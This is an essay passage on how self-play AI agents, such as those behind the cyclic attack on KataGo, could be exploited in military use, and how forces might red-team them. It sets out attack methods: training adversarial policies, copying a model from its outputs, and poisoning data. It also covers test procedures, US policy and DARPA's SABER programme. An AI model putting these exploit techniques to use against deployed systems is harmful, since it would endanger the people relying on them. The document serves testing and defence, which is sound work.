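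Scharre gives the best reasons to think that game agents' strengths would be valuable in war. OpenAI Five could coordinate attacks to do exactly the right amount of damage at the right moment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, pursued several attacks at once in different parts of the board. Game agents can also switch between caution and aggression more readily than people, and they rarely make the careless mistakes that even experts make. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said his own play depended heavily on forcing human opponents into errors.

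A military might reasonably accept an exploitable agent in exchange for these strengths. In the first illustration, the agent remains a very good weapon if the enemy can use the exploit only rarely. It might win a short war before the enemy discovers the weakness. That choice looks much worse in a long war, or against an enemy that prepared an exploit in peacetime.

Scharre does not argue that militaries should ignore the weaknesses. OpenAI had to modify its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, each time the publisher changed the game. In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes. The audience chose a weak combination, and the agent kept to its familiar tactics even though these did not suit the team. The available weapons and the terrain change in similar ways during a war, but developers do not have time to modify the agent first.

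*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the most direct argument against applying results from games to war. It compares war with eight conditions that economist Erik Brynjolfsson and computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable for machine learning. For example, machine learning works best when developers have plenty of representative data, clear goals and feedback, and a problem that doesn't change rapidly. War offers few examples, its goals are often disputed, and each side tries to change the problem for the other. Games provide all the conditions that war lacks, so success in games may be weak evidence of success in battle.

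On this view, armed forces will get more from AI in logistics and administration than in combat, and fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible. The warning about self-play agents would then apply to few weapons, because few armies would trust a learned policy to fight alone. The same disorder of combat could also protect the agents that did fight. KataGo's adversary could prepare its trap without interruption from outside the game, but an enemy aircraft trying something similar might come under fire from the ground or lose sight of its target in a cloud.

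But the essay also acknowledges that automation can work in well-defined combat situations, and a dogfight between two aircraft is much more like a game than an entire war is. It predicts that enemies will move the fighting towards places and methods an AI system has not been trained for. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect armies to use fewer learned combat policies, but it gives little reason to trust the ones they do use.

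People also fall for tricks. Feldman and colleagues compare combat between AI systems to unarmed fighting, in which each fighter tries to make the other misjudge the situation. A well-trained fighter strikes by reflex when an opponent lowers their guard, so the opponent has a reason to lower it on purpose. If human forces can be effective despite being exploitable, it would be unfair to reject an autonomous weapon just because someone can find a way to beat it.

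Human forces, by contrast, vary and learn. Two pilots with the same training will still differ in experience and judgement, so a trick that defeats one may fail against the other. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* concedes that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a modern company of soldiers, but doubts that the company would keep fighting in the same way. Soldiers also repair faults in their equipment. Parnas recalled that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to modify software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

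Developers can also make agents vary their behavior and learn, and they can update every weapon much faster than an army can retrain every soldier. The Go results suggest that getting an agent to learn enough from each defeat is the harder problem. The retrained programs had to learn each variation of the cyclic attack separately, which people don't have to do. An army whose agents learn this way could send out updates every week and still be vulnerable to the enemy's next variation.

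## How can armed forces find these weaknesses first?

Armed forces could find an agent's weaknesses first by training their own attackers against it before it enters service. US policy already requires autonomous weapons to work against an enemy who adapts, but it does not specify how to test this.

### What US rules require

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour in response to the weapon. The Directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and any other enemy action that stops a weapon from working as designed, so it is broad enough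 to include manoeuvres that make an agent blunder.

In 2012, the Department of Defense wrote that testing "will ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee that an agent has no exploitable weakness.

The testing rules apply to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check that any AI is robust, and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals, but the testing rules still apply. The Directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as a decoy drone with a learned policy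 for evading pursuit.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. It sets the general duties above, but it doesn't require anyone to train an attacker against the weapon and sets no minimum effort or pass mark. Its instructions on minimising failure also concentrate on unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects the commander did not mean to hit. An agent that an enemy can reliably shoot down might never attack the wrong target, so testers looking mainly for unintended engagements could miss the problem.

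It is unclear whether the 2023 text was still in force in late 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. No new version appeared to be public by early November, but that is weak evidence that the old one still applied, because the department does not always announce revisions. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

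The June memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, and a plan that includes an AI test range. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Testers could satisfy that definition by varying the weather and terrain, without including an opponent who searches for the system's mistakes.

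### A test with trained attackers

The Go experiments suggest how to test an agent against an enemy who adapts. A test of this kind would have six steps.

1. **Freeze the agent.** The developers put the exact version they plan to field into a simulator, with its real sensor limits, reaction times and safety rules. If the agent uses search, it gets only as much as it would have time for in combat.

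2. **Set the attackers' access and budget.** Before the test starts, the testers state what the attacking team may use and how much computation it may spend.

3. **Train the exploiters.** The team trains several opponents against the agent, from different starting points and with different rewards, because luck affects which weaknesses an attacker finds. Experienced pilots or drone operators also study the winning fights and try to copy them, as Pelrine did in Go.

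4. **Report win rate against computation.** The team records how often each exploiter wins at each stage of its training. It also trains an ordinary opponent with the same amount of computation. If that opponent wins just as often, the exploiter may simply be a better fighter.

5. **Check the attacks outside the simulator.** Some exploits will depend on errors in the simulator. The team tries the best ones in a more detailed simulation, then with real vehicles where this is safe.

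6. **Repair the agent and start again.** The developers retrain the agent and confirm that it still performs well against ordinary opponents. Some attackers then continue from the old exploits and others start from scratch, since both approaches found new weaknesses in Go.

The attackers' access should match what a real enemy might have. The table gives four possible levels.

| Access | What the attackers may use | The enemy this represents |
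|---|---|---|
| Observation | Records of the agent's fights | One that has only met the weapon in battle |
| Substitute | A similar agent that they train themselves | One that can guess how the agent learned |
| Gray-box | Unlimited practice against the agent | One that has a working copy |
| Full | The agent's network and training simulator as well | One that has stolen the developers' files |

Testing at several levels would also show how much secrecy protects the weapon. If attackers win easily with a copy but fail with a substitute, the force has good reason to spend money on making captured weapons erase their software. If they win with a substitute, secrecy offers little protection and the agent itself needs repair.

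Whether testing finds a weakness can depend on how much computation the attackers are given. If KataGo's developers had tested it with attackers who could use 1% of the computation used to train it, that would have been more than enough to find the passing attack, but far less than the cyclic attack took. The developers could have repaired the passing fault, seen no further attack succeed, and approved a program that would still lose nearly every game to the cyclic adversary. A state at war might well spend as much on beating an important enemy weapon as on building one of its own, so a testing budget of a few percent of the weapon's development budget could be far too low.

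### Why ordinary trials miss the problem

Suppose an agent wins 300 test fights in a row. An agent that loses 1% of its fights would do this only about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that this agent loses less than 1% of fights against opponents like those in the test, but they have learned almost nothing about how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

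In the notation used earlier for exploitability, ordinary trials estimate the average of *u*(*q*, *p*) over the opponents *q* that the testers chose. An enemy looks for the *q* that scores highest against the agent's policy *p*. Running more fights makes the average more precise but does not help the testers find that opponent. If one test opponent in 100,000 found the exploit by chance, a trial of 10,000 fights would miss it about 90% of the time.

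Testing a system against a library of known attacks can show whether an old weakness has returned, but it cannot reveal a new one. The final defender in the nine-round Go experiment would have passed such a test, but it was vulnerable to the next adversary.

Even a serious search can miss a weakness. The opponents that Timbers and colleagues trained missed some of their victims' exploitability even in small games. A combat simulator is far too complex for anyone to calculate an agent's true exploitability, so testers cannot know how much they have missed. An honest certificate would give the highest win rate that any attacker achieved, along with the attackers' access and computation, without declaring the agent safe.

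Testers could check the attacking team by secretly giving it an older agent with a known weakness. If the team misses that weakness with its normal budget, its failure to find one in the new agent is little evidence that the new agent has none. If the team finds it, a failure on the new agent is better evidence but still limited, because known weaknesses may be easier to find than unknown ones.

### DARPA's red team

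DARPA is trying to build a red team, a group of testers who play the enemy, to attack AI-enabled weapons under realistic conditions. Its *SABER* describes a programme to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the US could deploy within one to three years. DARPA wants the team to serve as a model for a permanent red-teaming process across the Defense Department.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers for prospective bidders, several contractors form the red team and share everything they develop. Another group gives them information about the vehicles at the start of the programme and again once it has planned the exercises. The red team therefore has some inside knowledge of its targets, as an enemy with good intelligence would.

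Researchers have known since 2014 that an attacker who controls an AI system's inputs can manipulate it. DARPA lists later attacks, including corrupting a system's training data, showing a camera patterns that it misreads, and copying a model by studying its outputs. The agency notes that researchers usually try these in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and that the risks to weapons in use "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that nobody had a well-developed way to assess systems already in service, and that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks.

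DARPA's list of attacks does not include adversarial policies, which work without fooling a camera or corrupting data. But an enemy could practise against a copied model, so a realistic exercise might combine model copying with an adversarial policy. The red team could steal an approximate copy of a drone's policy, train an adversarial policy against it, and fly the resulting manoeuvres against the real drone. DARPA's description of SABER reports no results, so it does not yet show how vulnerable these vehicles are.

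Other evidence suggests the department has trouble following even its existing AI guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and their tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance, not dogfighting. Still, an exploit in the field would be hard to notice if nobody was monitoring the agent.

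The same audit found that the office responsible for helping staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February. A department that struggles to staff this office would probably also struggle to find enough specialists for repeated adversarial tests.

### Limiting the damage from a missed weakness

Testing cannot find every weakness, so a force also needs to limit how much an enemy gains from those it misses. One method is to randomly assign different policies to the weapons in a fleet, much as DeepMind used a different AlphaStar agent for each game against the professionals.

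The earlier illustration used an agent that wins 99% of ordinary fights but only 5% of those in which the enemy uses an exploit. Suppose a fleet has *N* equally common policies of this standard, and the enemy has an exploit for one of them. The enemy can't tell which policy it is facing, so it tries the exploit in every fight. If the exploit also transfers to a share *t* of the other policies, it works in a share of fights equal to

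1/*N* + *t* × (1 − 1/*N*).

With a single policy, the fleet wins 5% of its fights. With ten policies, it wins about 90% if the exploit transfers to none of the others, but only 64% if it transfers to 30% of them. Doubling the number of policies to twenty raises the 64% to 68%, while keeping ten and reducing transfer to 10% raises it to 81%. A force would therefore gain more from policies that learned in very different ways than from many runs of the same method.

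Armed forces would have to train each extra policy and test it against attackers. Under the Directive, a version with substantially different algorithms may also need its own approval from senior officials. And pilots flying alongside the drones would find it harder to predict what the nearest one will do.

Frequent updates also protect the fleet, by making an enemy's captured copy obsolete. But an update can introduce a weakness. The researchers' repair for the passing attack would have done so if KataGo's developers had adopted it. The Directive requires testers to check that later changes have not harmed critical safety features, but an update could pass that check and still give the enemy a new exploit.

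Thorough testing also limits how often a force can update its weapons. A search as large as the one that retrained the cyclic adversary would take almost 12 days on a hundred processors, so a force that updated weekly would deploy each version before the search had finished.

Limits on a weapon's mission can reduce the damage from any one exploit. The 2023 Directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for instructions. Scharre points out that the limit on area was new that year. A shorter mission gives the enemy less time to set a slow trap and fewer chances to watch how the weapon behaves, but it doesn't protect against an exploit that works at once, like the pose that made the simulated runner fall over. Limits also reduce what the weapon can do, and an enemy who learns them could stall until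 the weapon breaks off or wait just outside its area.

The agent could also hand control to a simpler program with fixed rules when it seems to be in trouble. This helps only if the simpler program does better than the agent does under attack. It would not have helped in Ma and colleagues' pursuit game, where the trained predators, even under attack, caught prey more often than predators with fixed rules did.

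Even a good backup program helps only if the alarm that triggers it is accurate. Suppose an exploit appears in 5% of fights, the alarm detects it four times out of five, and the backup wins 40% of the fights it takes over. For the agent in the earlier illustration, using the backup in exploited fights adds 1.4 percentage points to its overall win rate. But if the alarm also goes off in 5% of ordinary fights, the agent hands over many fights it would have won, which lowers its win rate by 2.8 points. The backup would raise the overall win rate only if the false-alarm rate were below about 2.5%. An enemy that knew about the alarm could also set it off deliberately to face the weaker program.

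A whole fleet may need a fallback too. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Automation contributed to both mistakes, although people were supervising the system. After the second, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. A force that discovered a serious exploit might likewise have to withdraw every weapon with the same policy. To keep fighting, it would have to pay to keep other weapons and trained crews ready to replace them.

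### Should testing come before purchase?

The argument for buying first is that delay can also get people killed. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November, so some details may have changed.

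The memorandum applies only to counter-drone systems, where the case for speed is especially strong. A base under attack can't use a weapon that hasn't been approved, and drones change so quickly that a weapon tested for a year may arrive too late to be useful. Sharing test results between services also makes sense for hardware, but it is riskier for a learned policy because a small software update could introduce a weakness that wasn't there during the earlier tests.

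The department's wider plans for autonomous weapons include Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 and which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the department buys in large numbers. This is better than trusting a manufacturer's claims, but a competition among ordinary opponents can miss an exploit, like any other ordinary trial. The organisers could fix this cheaply by giving the losing teams a copy of the winning agent and inviting them back with opponents trained to beat it.

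Requiring certification before purchase would mean searching for exploits before placing large orders. The June memorandum orders standard test methods but does not make passing the tests a condition of purchase. The Directive's approvals, which come before development and fielding, don't require an adversarial test. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal to create a robotics command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. That would put testing closer to the people who use the weapons, but could also put testers under pressure to pass systems that their own command wants. As of October, the proposal was only in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

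Scharre wants the department to adopt AI faster. In CNAS's article, he blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, not on policies governing AI's use. He also writes that methods for making sure AI is trustworthy "will need to catch up". If he is right about the causes, the department could remove much of the delay without testing less.

The Go experiments give a rough idea of how much delay testing might add. Training the attackers in all nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $370,000, far less than the price of a combat aircraft. A hundred GPUs would take about 51 days if the work divided perfectly. That is within the longer development cycles in Ukraine but far beyond the two-week ones. A detailed flight simulator might run much more slowly than Go, and tests with real vehicles would add more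 time and money.

A force could buy the weapons in stages instead of waiting for the whole search to finish. It could field a few after the first rounds of testing, then order more as the attackers used more computation without finding a serious exploit. The force would have some weapons to fight with in the meantime, and any weakness the attackers had missed would affect fewer of them. But early fielding also gives the enemy an earlier chance to capture a weapon. If its software survived, the enemy could start training its own attackers before the force's testers had finished.
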